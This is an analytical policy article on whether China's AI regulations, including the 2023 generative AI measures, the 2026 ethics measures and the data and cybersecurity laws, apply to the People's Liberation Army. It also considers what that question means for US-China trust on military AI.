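# Whether China's AI Safety Rules Bind the People's Liberation Army, and Why the Answer Matters for Trust

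## Who writes the rules for Chinese companies and who writes them for the army

China regulates artificial intelligence (AI) through laws, ministry rules, technical standards and policy papers, most of which cover companies that offer AI services to the public. The country's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are separate from the ordinary government and answer to the Chinese Communist Party through the Central Military Commission (CMC), which Xi Jinping chairs. The CMC writes the army's internal regulations. Whether an AI rule applies to the army depends on which body issued it, how it defines its scope, and what it leaves to the CMC.

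Foreign governments have a practical reason to ask whether China's AI rules bind its army. In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Two months later Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of military AI, though neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). A government deciding how far to rely on such a promise will look for domestic rules that put it into effect, and China has published many AI rules. If those rules don't cover the army, strict regulation of chatbots is weak evidence of how the army will control drones or command software.

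Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has argued for "AI safety in parallel" between the United States and China. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) presents this as a modest and pragmatic course. A column in Jewish World Review quotes him as saying that unless each side can see something of the other's safety work, leaders "will understandably assume the worst". Leaders can see least of the other side's safety work in military AI.

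### Two chains of authority

The National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, passes laws, and its Standing Committee does so between sessions. The Constitution sets up two parallel bodies below the legislature. In the NPC's official English text, Article 85 makes the State Council, the central government, the highest administrative organ of the state. Ministries answer to it and its Premier. Article 93 gives leadership of the armed forces to the Central Military Commission (CMC), whose chair has authority over the generals.

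Even formally, the legislature has less control over the commission than over the government. Article 92 makes the State Council responsible to the NPC and requires it to report on its work. Article 94 makes the commission's chair responsible to the NPC and its Standing Committee but does not mention a report. In any case, the commission answers to the Party. Article 21 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020) puts the armed forces under Party leadership, and the Party has its own Central Military Commission, which in practice has the same members as the state one.

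The civilian and military chains of authority overlap in places. Article 89 of the Constitution gives the State Council a part in developing national defence, though not in commanding troops. The Central Military Commission can propose bills to the legislature as well as make military regulations, under Article 15 of the defence law (China Justice Observer, *Law of China on National Defense*).

A bigger complication is that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which wrote most of China's AI-specific rules, looks like a civilian agency but is partly a Party body. *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), from DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, traces it back to the Party's propaganda system. A 2018 State Council notice described it as one institution with two nameplates and listed it among the bodies directly under the Party's Central Committee.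 This Party status does not place the CAC in the army's chain of command, which runs from the Party through the Central Military Commission (CMC). The CAC's known powers come from a 2014 State Council authorisation covering online content and from three later laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, none of which gives it authority over soldiers.

### Which ranks of rule can bind soldiers

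The National People's Congress's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) sets out who may make each kind of rule and which kind prevails when rules conflict. The Constitution comes first, then laws, then State Council regulations, then the departmental rules of ministries and regulators. Technical standards and voluntary frameworks rank below all of these. A separate article, numbered 117 since 2023, covers military regulations.

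A law passed by the NPC or its Standing Committee can bind the army. Article 5 of the Constitution requires the armed forces, like every state organ, political party and enterprise, to "abide by the Constitution and the law", and Article 23 of the defence law repeats the duty. Chinese statutes therefore cover the PLA by default, but several that matter for AI contain an exception, usually a clause that leaves military matters to the CMC.

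A CAC rule starts from the opposite end. Article 91 of the Legislation Law lets ministries and similar bodies make rules only within their own authority, and only to carry out a law or a State Council regulation or order. Without such a basis they may not add to the duties of citizens or organisations, nor enlarge their own powers. Since the CAC has no authority over the armed forces, its rules ordinarily do not bind them, and this is so whether or not the text has a military exemption. Readers who search a CAC measure for the word "military", find nothing and conclude that it must cover the army have the presumption backwards. (A statute could in principle give the CAC a task that takes in military networks, which is why "ordinarily" is the right word.)

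It is less clear whether State Council regulations bind the army. The Legislation Law places them above departmental rules but does not rank them against military regulations. *Quick look at China's new regulations on military legislation (Part 1)* (2017), a legal blog's summary of the CMC's own rules on the subject, puts the two at the same level. Practice also suggests that State Council regulations do not bind soldiers on their own. Where a matter affects both soldiers and civilians, the State Council and the CMC tend to issue a regulation together, which they would hardly need to do if the State Council's signature were enough. Article 77 of the Legislation Law provides for this on matters of national defence development, with the Premier and the CMC chair both signing. One could still argue that "the law" in Article 5 of the Constitution is broad enough to include State Council regulations,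 so that soldiers must obey them too.

Such joint instruments exist for ordinary matters. The blog's example is the export of military goods. A list of military legislation from China Daily (2009) includes the Basic Flight Rules of 2007, which have two signatures because air force and airline pilots share airspace. China Daily's *Laws and Policies* (2009) includes a closer precedent for AI, a set of measures from December 2004 in which the State Council and the CMC jointly set out how the PLA would apply the civilian law on medicines. China could handle AI in the same way, with a civilian law and a joint instrument applying it to the PLA.

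| Kind of rule | Who issues it | Example | Does it bind soldiers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | NPC or its Standing Committee | Criminal Procedure Law | Yes, unless the legislature makes an exception |
| Joint regulation | State Council and CMC | Basic Flight Rules | Yes, and civilians too |
| Military regulation | CMC | Regulations on military legislation | Yes, and nobody else |
| State Council regulation | State Council alone | Open government information regulations | Doubtful |
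| Departmental rule | Ministries, CAC | Generative AI measures of 2023 | Ordinarily no |
| Technical or national standard | Standards bodies | TC260-003, on training data and model outputs | Not by itself |
| Voluntary framework | Expert and standards committees | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | No |

The examples in the last three rows come from *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) and are typical of what people mean by China's AI rules. A standard is mandatory only when a binding rule or a contract requires it. A contract can require a military supplier to follow a standard, but the obligation then comes from the contract.

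*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) lists the notable Chinese documents on AI governance up to 2023 and the bodies behind each. Those bodies include the CAC, several ministries, the State Council and an expert committee tied to the science ministry, but not the CMC. Two of the documents, a 2020 outline on building a society under the rule of law and 2022 opinions on ethics in science and technology, carry the name of the Party's Central Committee, whose authority the army accepts. But both are policy guidance, and someone in the military chain of command would presumably have to turn them into orders before a unit had anything definite to obey.

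The Central Military Commission (CMC) writes the rules for the army. Article 117 of the Legislation Law has it make military regulations "in accordance with the Constitution and laws", while the theatre commands, the services and the People's Armed Police may make lesser military rules. Both kinds apply only within the armed forces. The same article lets the CMC decide how its regulations are made. It last did so in January 2024, when Xi signed revised regulations on military legislation with 85 entries in 13 chapters, according to Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate revised regulations on military legislation* (2024).

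### Whether a rule applies, whether anyone enforces it, and whether outsiders can tell

These questions can have different answers for the same rule, though arguments about China's AI rules and the PLA often treat them as one. An example from criminal justice shows how.

The Criminal Procedure Law is an NPC statute, so it applies to military investigators and courts. The army evidently accepts this, since it has gone to the legislature when it wanted to depart from the text. In February 2023 the Standing Committee authorised the armed forces to adjust the law's application in wartime. The decision (National People's Congress, 2023) lists the provisions open to adjustment, from jurisdiction and defence to trial and the carrying out of sentences, and leaves the specific measures to the CMC. NPC Observer, a website that follows the legislature, remarks in *The Content and Context of Chinese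 Military's New Authority* (2023) that the list covers nearly everything in the statute. The army must still keep to the law's basic principles, systems and procedures. The decision does not define "wartime", and NPC Observer expects the CMC to read it as more than a declared war.

Before this request, the Standing Committee had authorised temporary departures from statute for three other military reforms, according to NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023). So the principle that a law binds the army has some practical effect.

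Enforcement looks weaker. In 2007 the army's General Political Department, since abolished, issued its own wartime rules on criminal procedure. NPC Observer cites one Chinese scholar who thought the department might have exceeded its powers and another who wrote that some of the rules conflict with the statute. Nobody outside the army appears to have struck the rules down in the fifteen years or so before the 2023 decision, and NPC Observer suggests that fixing this defect may have been an unstated reason for the decision.

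China reviews civilian and military rules through separate systems. The State Council files its regulations with the Standing Committee, which can annul any that conflict with a law, and departments file their rules with the State Council. Articles 108 to 110 of the Legislation Law, which set up this civilian system, do not mention military regulations. According to NPC Observer, the CMC's own Legislative Affairs Bureau reviews the military rules that lower bodies file with the commission. Article 110 lets the CMC ask the Standing Committee to review a State Council regulation, but does not give the State Council the same right over military regulations. As of 2023, however, none of the high state institutions with the right to demand a review, including the CMC, had ever used it.

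The Legislation Law requires laws, State Council regulations and departmental rules to be published in official gazettes, but it does not require this for military regulations. NPC Observer doubts that the public will ever learn what the CMC did with its wartime powers, and notes that the CMC's general provisions on criminal procedure, from December 2022, also remain unpublished. Foreigners know of the 2007 rules because Chinese academics wrote about them in journals. The CMC's openness varies and may be shrinking. It released the full text of its 2017 regulations on military legislation, including an article on treaties that concern the military, but when the 2024 revision appeared, the South China Morning Post reported that the full text had not yet come out.

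The PLA might have strict internal rules on testing autonomous weapons that no foreigner has read, or it might have none. The lack of a published rule is poor evidence for either. Even if a statute plainly applied to the army, a foreign government would still have to guess who checks compliance.

### One word for safety and security

The phrase "AI safety rules" is ambiguous in Chinese, which uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. In *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), Zhao (2026), a computer scientist at Wuhan University, borrows a distinction between the two. Safety means that the system does not harm its surroundings, while security means that threats in the surroundings do not harm the system. English has a word for each, so Britain could mark the difference in 2025 by renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Zhao proposes that engineers use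 another Chinese word, *anbao*, for security.

Zhao worries about engineering reviews. Suppose a carmaker argues that its self-driving system handles every hazard it has identified, but an attacker could install a false software update that changes how the car perceives the road. Reviewers who use one word for both problems may check the list of hazards and never ask for evidence about the update's digital signature.

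In AI policy, *anquan* also covers the control of speech. The CAC's early rules on algorithms require providers to complete *anquan* assessments, and Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, finds that their purpose was to stop content that was politically sensitive or infringed citizens' economic and social rights. Wong and Fedasiuk go further, arguing that China has so far viewed model safety primarily as regime security. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) draws a similar conclusion from a set of March 2025 CAC standards.

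That reading does not fit every document. In July 2024 the Party leadership called for oversight systems "to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", in its own English translation. The clause follows food, drugs and biological hazards in a passage on disasters, so Sheehan infers that it concerns large-scale dangers to the public, not what chatbots write. Only the context can show which meaning applies, and where the context is unclear, he translates the word as "safety/security".

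The ambiguity of *anquan* matters more for an army than for a chatbot company. A rule to keep an enemy out of a targeting system and a rule to keep that system from firing on the wrong people could both be called *anquan* rules. Any army has its own reasons to keep intruders out, so a foreign government would learn little about the risk of an accidental attack from finding the first kind of rule in the PLA.

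## The 2023 generative AI measures and other rules for public services

People who say that China regulates chatbots usually mean the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The CAC issued them in July 2023 with six other civilian bodies: the planning commission, the ministries of education, science, industry and public security, and the broadcasting regulator. No military body signed. As a departmental rule, the measures would not ordinarily bind the army. Their wording also separately excludes most PLA systems, along with a great many civilian ones.

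### Article 2, clause by clause

Article 2 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) defines their scope. In the English text held by AGORA, an archive of AI laws, the measures apply to anyone using generative AI "to provide services to the public in the [mainland] PRC". They cover a system only if it meets every part of that phrase.

The measures cover only generative AI, which Article 22 defines as technology that can produce content such as text, images, audio or video. This excludes a good deal of military AI, such as software that classifies radar returns as aircraft or birds.

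It must also be a service that a provider offers to a user. Article 22 counts "organizations and individuals" as providers, including those who offer a model through a programming interface (an API, which lets other software call the model). An army unit is an organisation, so this part of the test does not exclude the PLA.

Whether the measures apply depends mostly on the words "to the public." The measures define three terms but not "public," so it is arguable whether they cover, say, a service sold only to selected businesses. It is much harder to argue that they cover a closed military network, because soldiers using a system that nobody else can reach are no more "the public" than a bank's staff are when they use the bank's own software.

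Finally, the measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China. They would not apply if a PLA unit used a model to write social media posts for readers in the United States.

Article 2 also gives precedence to any other state provisions on using generative AI for news, film or art. The drafters therefore knew how to defer to another authority, but they did not mention the CMC, presumably because they saw no need.

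Article 2 ends by excluding industry associations, companies, universities, research institutions, cultural bodies and others that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. The list does not name the army, but it is open-ended because the official Chinese text closes it with *deng* ("and so on"). A PLA laboratory that offers nothing to the public would fall outside the measures even without this exclusion, so it does not matter whether it counts as a "research institution" under Article 2.

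The exclusion was added only in the final text. A comparison of the two texts by the law firm Han Kun shows that the CAC's April 2023 draft covered the "research and development" of generative AI products as well as their use. Even the draft required a service to the public, but a developer could reasonably worry that the CAC would scrutinize its internal research. The final text dropped the phrase, and Han Kun (2023) told its clients that research and internal applications were now outside the measures. The change was a concession to industry rather than a deliberate military exemption, although it has the effect of one.

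A PLA system could also fall within the scope of Article 2, such as a recruitment office's chatbot on a public website. The CAC would still lack authority over the office that runs it, unless the army agreed to comply or hired a civilian company to operate the site. A closed military network is outside both the scope of the measures and the CAC's authority.

### What a covered developer has to do

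A company that does serve the public has considerable duties. Article 7 requires lawful sources for training data and foundation models, consent or another legal basis for personal information, and steps to make the data more accurate and diverse. Article 8 requires clear rules for the people who label data by hand and spot checks of their work. Providers must label generated images and video, keep users' inputs confidential and run a complaints system. When they find illegal content, they must stop it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities.

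Article 17 adds a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase vague enough to cover most public chatbots. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe the result as a "dual filing", in which the developer files its algorithm with the central CAC and separately files the generative service through the CAC's provincial office. A company that merely connects its own app to an already filed model only has to register with the local office.

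Technical standards such as TC260-003 detail the training-data and output tests. A national standard on the same subject goes further on data and calls for developers to set up procedures to exclude personal information and copyrighted works unless they have explicit permission. In its introduction to *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, doubts that the stricter parts can be enforced while Chinese AI companies compete so hard and replace their models so fast.

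The filing system has grown quickly. The Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), reports that 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing by 31 October 2026, and that local offices had registered 955 applications built on filed models. The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). There were therefore 497 new filings in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025. The pace also rose during 2026, from 48 filings in January and February, based on the end-of-February total of 796 given by the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, to 133 in September and October.

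These are counts of successful filings. The CAC's notice gives no figures for refusals, inspections or penalties, so it is hard to tell from the notice how demanding the process is or how often anyone ignores it.

On paper, the measures give regulators real powers of enforcement. Eight kinds of civilian department share supervision. Article 19 requires providers to explain their training data, models and algorithms to inspectors who ask, and to give them technical help. Most penalties come from other statutes on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those set no penalty, the regulator can warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order a correction, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. PwC (2023), the accounting firm, noted that the final version removed the April 2023 draft's fines and its power to end a service altogether.

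In practice, rules of this kind are easiest to enforce where the public obtains the product. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the measures took effect, a leading app store said it was removing nearly 100 apps connected with ChatGPT. The operator, as quoted by Han Kun, said the apps lacked the licences they needed to operate in China, and it referred their developers to the earlier rules on synthetic media. Filed services must also prominently display the model's name and filing number so that users, journalists and foreign researchers can check them. By late 2025 the CAC was focusing its enforcement on abuses of AI such as impersonation, according to the law firm summary in Bird & Bird's *China TMT*. A closed military network has no app store that could remove a product and no public page that could display its filing number.

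### The same test on neighbouring rules

The rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, have a different scope, covering providers who use algorithms to push internet information to users in China. Han Kun lists five types of algorithm: those that generate content, personalise feeds, rank items, filter searches, and handle dispatch and decisions. Armies also dispatch and make decisions, but the rules cover an algorithm for these tasks only when it is part of an internet information service, such as one that sends drivers to passengers. The duties suit such services, since providers must let users turn off personalisation, must not charge customers different prices based on their habits, and must have a mode for minors.

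The deep-synthesis rules of January 2023 cover generated voices, faces, text, music and virtual people. They reach further up the supply chain, binding the companies that supply the technology as well as those that run the service. They too concern internet information services, which would not include a commander's briefing with a synthetic voice on an isolated network.

Rules on human-like AI, issued by the CAC and four other departments, took effect in July 2026 and return to the wording of the 2023 measures. Zhang and Cai (2026), in *今起施行，拟人不替代人！创意海报带你读懂AI拟人化新规*, a newspaper guide, quote the scope clause, which covers services to the public within China that simulate a person's character, thinking and way of talking and offer continuing emotional interaction. A provider must submit a security assessment once it has one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, among other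 triggers. The rules forbid virtual partners and virtual relatives for minors. A morale app that kept lonely conscripts company over a military intranet would offer emotional interaction but would not be a service to the public.

The rules on human-like interactive AI services exclude customer-service bots, work assistants, teaching tools and research tools, so long as no continuing emotional relationship is involved, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026). An AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, will usually count as a work assistant if it books travel or writes code, so these rules won't apply to it. The 2023 measures still apply if the agent generates content and its maker offers it to the mainland public. Neither set of rules covers an agent that plans supply convoys for a PLA brigade.

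### The ethics measures are different

The AI ethics measures are not limited to services offered to the public, which makes them much more relevant to the army. The industry ministry published a draft in 2025. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* summarises the draft's purpose as making organisations confirm that their technology neither endangers human lives nor undermines the Party-led social order. The ministry and nine other departments adopted the final measures on 20 March 2026 and announced them in early April, according to Digital Policy Alert.

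According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, Article 2 covers AI research and development within China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Nothing in the text excludes military work. Read literally, the rules require a review when a university laboratory or a PLA institute develops an autonomous drone for the navy, because that research has an obvious bearing on life and health.

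The review and registration procedures do not fit a PLA institute, however. An organisation's own ethics committee reviews a project first, and certain high-risk projects then go to outside experts. Local authorities or "relevant competent departments" arrange the outside review, and Article 33 defines the latter as departments under the State Council. Organisations must also register their committees and high-risk projects on a national platform and report every year. A weapons laboratory seems unlikely to enter its projects there. The measures also appear to come from civilian departments, since Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls all ten issuers "government departments". The usual presumption that departmental rules do not bind soldiers therefore applies.

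That does not settle the question, because the 2026 measures rest on the more general science and technology ethics measures of 2023, which fill any gaps in them. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023) lists ten issuing bodies, the last of which is the Science and Technology Committee of the Central Military Commission. The official notice also names this committee as an issuer, and adds that the Central Science and Technology Commission, a Party body, had agreed to the text.

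One reading of the military committee's signature is that military researchers must follow the measures. Several of the other signatories, such as the Chinese Academy of Sciences, are bodies with large numbers of researchers under them or among their members, rather than ministries, and the military committee may have signed for its own researchers in the same way. The Party commission's approval also carries weight with the army, which answers to the Party.

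However, the text does not explain how the measures would work inside the armed forces. The full version, AGORA's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), again gives supervision to local authorities and State Council ministries, and has the science ministry build the registration platform. Its only requirement on national security and state secrets is that the work be done properly and according to law. The Legislation Law also does not name the committee among the bodies that may make military rules, so the committee's signature may record agreement without creating a duty. The committee may have meant to apply the same principles to military research through its own instructions, which it would not have to publish.

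Read literally, the final ethics measures cover military research by civilian institutions, but it is unclear whether they cover the PLA's own research. Among these rules, the military signature on the 2023 measures is still the best evidence that the CMC accepted any published duty to review AI research.

### One model in three places

Suppose a Chinese company trains a large language model and deploys it as a chatbot for anyone in China, a drafting tool for its own staff, and a copy on a PLA network with no internet connection. In the table, the PLA copy is assumed to be for soldiers only.

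| Rules | Public chatbot | Internal company tool | Closed PLA network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Apply | Do not apply | Do not apply |
| Recommendation and deep-synthesis rules | Apply to the relevant functions | Ordinarily do not apply | Do not apply |
| Human-like AI measures, 2026 | Apply if it offers continuing emotional interaction | Do not apply | Do not apply |
| AI ethics measures, 2026 | Apply to development that poses ethical risks | Apply to development that poses ethical risks | Apply to the company's development work on the same terms; doubtful for the PLA's own |

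The model could be identical in all three places, down to the last parameter. On the 2023 measures, the internal tool and the military copy get the same answer for the same reason, and the drafters may have been thinking only of the internal tool. (The company's staff do remain subject to ordinary statutes on data and personal information.)

The chatbot's security assessment provides a little information about the military copy, since the two began as the same model. The company will have checked its training data and tested how the model answers forbidden questions. But the CAC's filing covers the chatbot service, and the PLA could retrain its copy on military documents, remove the refusals and connect it to other software without changing anything in the public filing. A foreign analyst who looked up the chatbot's filing number and tried it out would be testing a different product from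 the one the army uses.

### Would it help if the rules did apply?

Most provisions in these rules would do little to make an army's AI safer. Chen Zihan (2026), writing in Legal Daily, describes three stages in Chinese AI governance. The law dealt first with data, algorithms and networks, then with content, and now, through the human-like AI measures, with relations between people and machines. The stages don't include loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' intentions and they can't stop it, or catastrophic misuse, such as using AI to help make a biological weapon.

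A few provisions of the 2023 measures touch on misuse. Article 4 bans content that advocates terrorism and forbids endangering other people's physical well-being, and Article 14 requires providers to act against users who break the law and to report them. A regulator could use these provisions against a chatbot that gave out recipes for nerve agents, but they do not mention such a danger or require any test of a model's capabilities. Article 4 deals at greater length with subversion, separatism, discrimination, intellectual property and the Core Socialist Values.

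If the 2023 measures applied in full to a model that summarises intelligence for a missile unit, the duty to make output more accurate and reliable would be useful. The unit would also have to respect copyright, label its images and set up a complaints portal. But the measures would not require anyone to show that an officer could overrule the model or switch it off.

The ethics measures come closer to addressing what a foreign government would want to know. Reviewers must ask whether a system stays robust in extreme conditions, whether its users can "control, guide, and intervene in" its basic operation, and whether its developers have an emergency plan and keep logs. The list of projects that need outside experts includes highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations with safety or health risks. The drafters probably had cars and hospitals in mind, but the description also fits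 autonomous weapons well. Reviewers should follow up on listed projects at least every six months, and they can suspend or end the work.

Even so, the committee that decides usually belongs to the organisation whose project it is reviewing, and the measures set no technical threshold for systems. China deals with loss of control more directly in its voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework. The civilian review system is also very new. In May 2026 the industry ministry started a pilot in selected provinces to work out how the reviews should run. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) cites the risks of algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as the reason for the pilot.

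## The data and cybersecurity laws, which leave military matters to the Central Military Commission

The AI rules for public services come mostly from ministries, which ordinarily cannot bind the army. The Data Security Law and the Cybersecurity Law rank higher because the Standing Committee of the NPC passed them, so they could bind soldiers. They also apply to AI, since models are trained on data and usually run on networks. But each law has one sentence near its end that leaves a military matter to the CMC.

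Apart from that sentence, both laws are broad enough to cover the army. The data law covers data handling anywhere in mainland China and defines data as any record of information, electronic or not. Article 2 of the cybersecurity law covers building, running, maintaining and using networks in the country, according to CSET's English translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026). The law defines a network as roughly any system of computers or terminals that collects, sends or processes information, a definition that would fit a command system or a drone's control link.

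### Article 54 of the Data Security Law

Under China's Data Security Law, the Central Military Commission (CMC) writes its own measures to protect military data, but the law is supposed to be their basis. English readers can easily conclude the opposite from DigiChina's translation, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), in which the CMC formulates the measures "according to provisions separate from this Law". In the Chinese original, printed below the translation, the CMC makes the measures separately but *yiju benfa*, "in accordance with this law". The National People's Congress uses the same phrase in its own English version.

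The first draft did not include the reference back to the law. In DigiChina's *China's 'Data Security Law (Draft)'*, a translation of the 2020 text, the clause is Article 50, and the CMC simply formulates the measures "separately". The drafters added the reference before the law passed in June 2021. Neither text includes a reason for the change.

Suppose an intruder alters the satellite images that a PLA unit uses to train a model to tell warships from ferries. Under the law's ordinary provisions, whoever handles data must have a security system covering the whole workflow (Article 27), and must deal with any incident at once and report it to the authorities (Article 29). If the images count as "important data", they must also assess the risks periodically and submit the results (Article 30). If Article 54 sets a minimum standard, the CMC's measures need some equivalent of each duty, perhaps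 with a military office receiving the reports. Other governments would have reason to welcome these duties, because a model trained on corrupted images could lead a crew to fire on the wrong ship.

The phrase may also only name the source of the CMC's authority, as such phrases often do in Chinese statutes. The Military Installations Protection Law (2021), which the legislature revised on the day it passed the data law, opens by naming the Constitution as its basis, although the Constitution sets no minimum standards for protecting military installations. If Article 54 uses the phrase in the same way, it gives the CMC a legal basis for its measures but does not dictate their content.

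However, the Legislation Law already requires military regulations to accord with the laws, so the phrase in Article 54 adds almost nothing if it only names a source of authority. This suggests that the phrase concerns content, though not strongly, because Chinese statutes often repeat themselves. At a minimum, the CMC could not lawfully adopt measures that contradict the Data Security Law's basic scheme, but it could still choose its own categories of data, deadlines and penalties.

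### Article 78 of the Cybersecurity Law is now Article 80

The military clause of the Cybersecurity Law is now Article 80, but sources from before 2026 cite it as Article 78. According to *China: Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* (Law Library of Congress, 2026), the Standing Committee amended the law in October 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026, for the first time since its adoption in 2016. Besides renumbering the clause, the amendment raised fines, extended the law's reach abroad and added an article on AI.

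CSET's translation numbers the military clause Article 79 because it omits Article 70, which penalises network operators who obstruct inspections or refuse to help the police. A Japanese translation from JETRO (2026), Japan's trade promotion agency, includes Article 70 and numbers the military clause 80. So does a machine translation on the website of NIAID, an American medical research institute.

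CSET translates the clause as "The Central Military Commission shall separately regulate the security protection of military networks." It has no equivalent of "in accordance with this law". The omission is more striking because the preceding article requires networks that hold state secrets to follow the secrecy rules "in addition to complying with this Law". The drafters therefore had wording for adding special rules to the general ones, but did not use it for military networks.

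Article 80 sets no minimum standard for the CMC's rules. Article 23 requires network operators to keep logs for at least six months, and Article 27 requires them to have an emergency plan and report incidents, but Article 80 does not oblige the CMC to copy either rule. The CMC may well require logs anyway, which would help anyone trying to find out why a military system had misread a radar track.

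The legislature could have brought the two clauses into line in 2025. NPC Observer lists two public consultations on the amendment, in 2022 and 2025, and two rounds of deliberation in the Standing Committee. The amendment renumbered the military clause but kept its wording. This is only modest evidence that the legislature was content with the difference, because an amendment about fines and AI had no particular need to address it.

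### A full exemption, or a duty to write parallel rules

The main argument for a full exemption is that few of the Cybersecurity Law's duties could still apply to the army, because most of the law concerns protecting networks and it leaves the protection of military networks to the CMC. The enforcement provisions also support a full exemption, since neither law names a military regulator and no provincial office is going to fine an army unit. Article 9 of the Cybersecurity Law gives supervision to the cyberspace, telecommunications and police authorities and "other relevant agencies", and the data law's list of regulators is also civilian, apart from the police and state security.

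The data law's chapter on state authorities is hard to read as a set of rules for the PLA. It provides for disciplining officials who neglect their duties, but it deals mainly with e-government and opening public data, and the Constitution lists the armed forces separately from state organs.

The argument on the other side is that neither clause exempts the army, since each gives the CMC a task. Chinese legislation uses similar wording elsewhere for filling in details, as in the June 2021 law on military personnel (PLA Daily, 2021). Article 34 of that law requires wages for officers and sergeants and a mechanism for regular increases, then leaves the structure and rates of pay to the CMC. The CMC could hardly use that clause to abolish officers' wages. The comparison is limited, however, because the personnel law is entirely about soldiers, while the data and cybersecurity laws mention the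 military only in passing.

Both laws are probably best read as requiring the CMC to make its own rules, with only the data law addressing their content. For civilian regulators, this has much the same effect as an exemption, since they stay out either way. The army's position differs in principle, because an exempt army could choose to have no rules, whereas under this reading it is in breach if none exist.

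The military clauses in the data and cybersecurity laws are less specific than the 2023 decision on wartime criminal procedure, which lists the provisions that can be adjusted. The two laws set no deadline for the Central Military Commission to issue its rules, and they don't settle whether their general duties apply to the army in the meantime.

The laws also do not define "military data" or "military network". A PLA hospital that treats civilians holds medical records that could count as either military or civilian data, and the same records could train a diagnostic model for both groups of patients. In practice, the CMC would presumably decide what counts as military, since no civilian regulator is likely to contest its decision.

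### Whether the measures exist

The CMC does not appear to have published any measures under Article 54, more than five years after the data law took effect. It has had the power to regulate military networks since June 2017. As with other military regulations, the lack of a public text is weak evidence that no measures exist.

The PLA probably has some rules on data security and cybersecurity, since it has its own reasons to keep intruders out. But outsiders can't tell whether those rules follow the data law's scheme, how far they extend to AI training data, or who checks that units obey them.

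Even a published text would mostly concern security against outside threats, which is only one meaning of *anquan*. The Cybersecurity Law defines cybersecurity as the ability to keep networks running reliably by preventing attacks, intrusions, illegal use and accidents. The mention of accidents comes closest to the word's other meaning, safety. But a network can run reliably while a model on it mistakes a fishing boat for a missile launcher, and neither law requires testing for such errors.

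### Does the new AI article reach the army?

Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* reports that China added AI to the law after members of the Standing Committee, local governments and members of the public asked for the revision to address it. Under the new Article 20, the state supports research on AI theory and algorithms and builds up training data and computing power. It also improves ethical norms and strengthens risk monitoring, assessment and "security supervision". Both Article 20 and Jiang's (2025) China Daily report, *AI support at heart of cybersecurity revision*, put the support for research first.

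Article 80 leaves the security protection of military networks to the CMC, but much of Article 20 is about research, infrastructure and ethics. A PLA institute developing an AI pilot is therefore not plainly outside Article 20, although the CMC is responsible for the security of the network on which the institute trains the pilot.

The question matters little in practice, though, because "the state" is the actor in every clause of Article 20. The article imposes no duty on anyone who builds or uses AI, whether a company or an army, and the law's penalty provisions don't mention it, so a PLA unit could hardly violate it. A foreign negotiator could cite nothing specific in it against the PLA beyond a national policy of watching for AI risks.

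Article 20 may matter more as a basis for later rules. Cowhig (2026), in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*, translates a newspaper article by Zou Xuegeng, a law professor in Beijing. Zou argues that the amendment wrote into statute an approach to governance previously scattered among regulations such as the generative AI measures. Ministries need a law or a State Council instrument behind their rules, so Article 20 could support new CAC rules on civilian AI. It would be a poor basis for a CAC rule on military AI, because it names no regulator and Article 9 keeps each department within its existing duties.

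### The drone regulation, which has two signatures

China's drone regulations show that it can write one text for civilians and soldiers. On 31 May 2023 Xi, as chair of the CMC, and Premier Li Qiang signed the Interim Regulations on the Flight of Unmanned Aircraft (2023), which took effect on 1 January 2024. China Justice Observer's *China Issues Regulations for UAV Management* (2023) describes them as a joint instrument of the State Council and the CMC. Because the CMC also issued them, their authority over the army does not depend on whether the State Council can give it orders.

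Article 2 binds anyone who flies drones or carries on related activities in mainland China, but whether a rule applies to a military drone may depend on the chapter. Chapter 2, on airworthiness permits, registration, insurance and pilots' licences, covers only "civil" drones. Chapter 3, on airspace and flights, mostly omits that word, and its rules on applying for a flight and giving way to crewed aircraft are general as worded.

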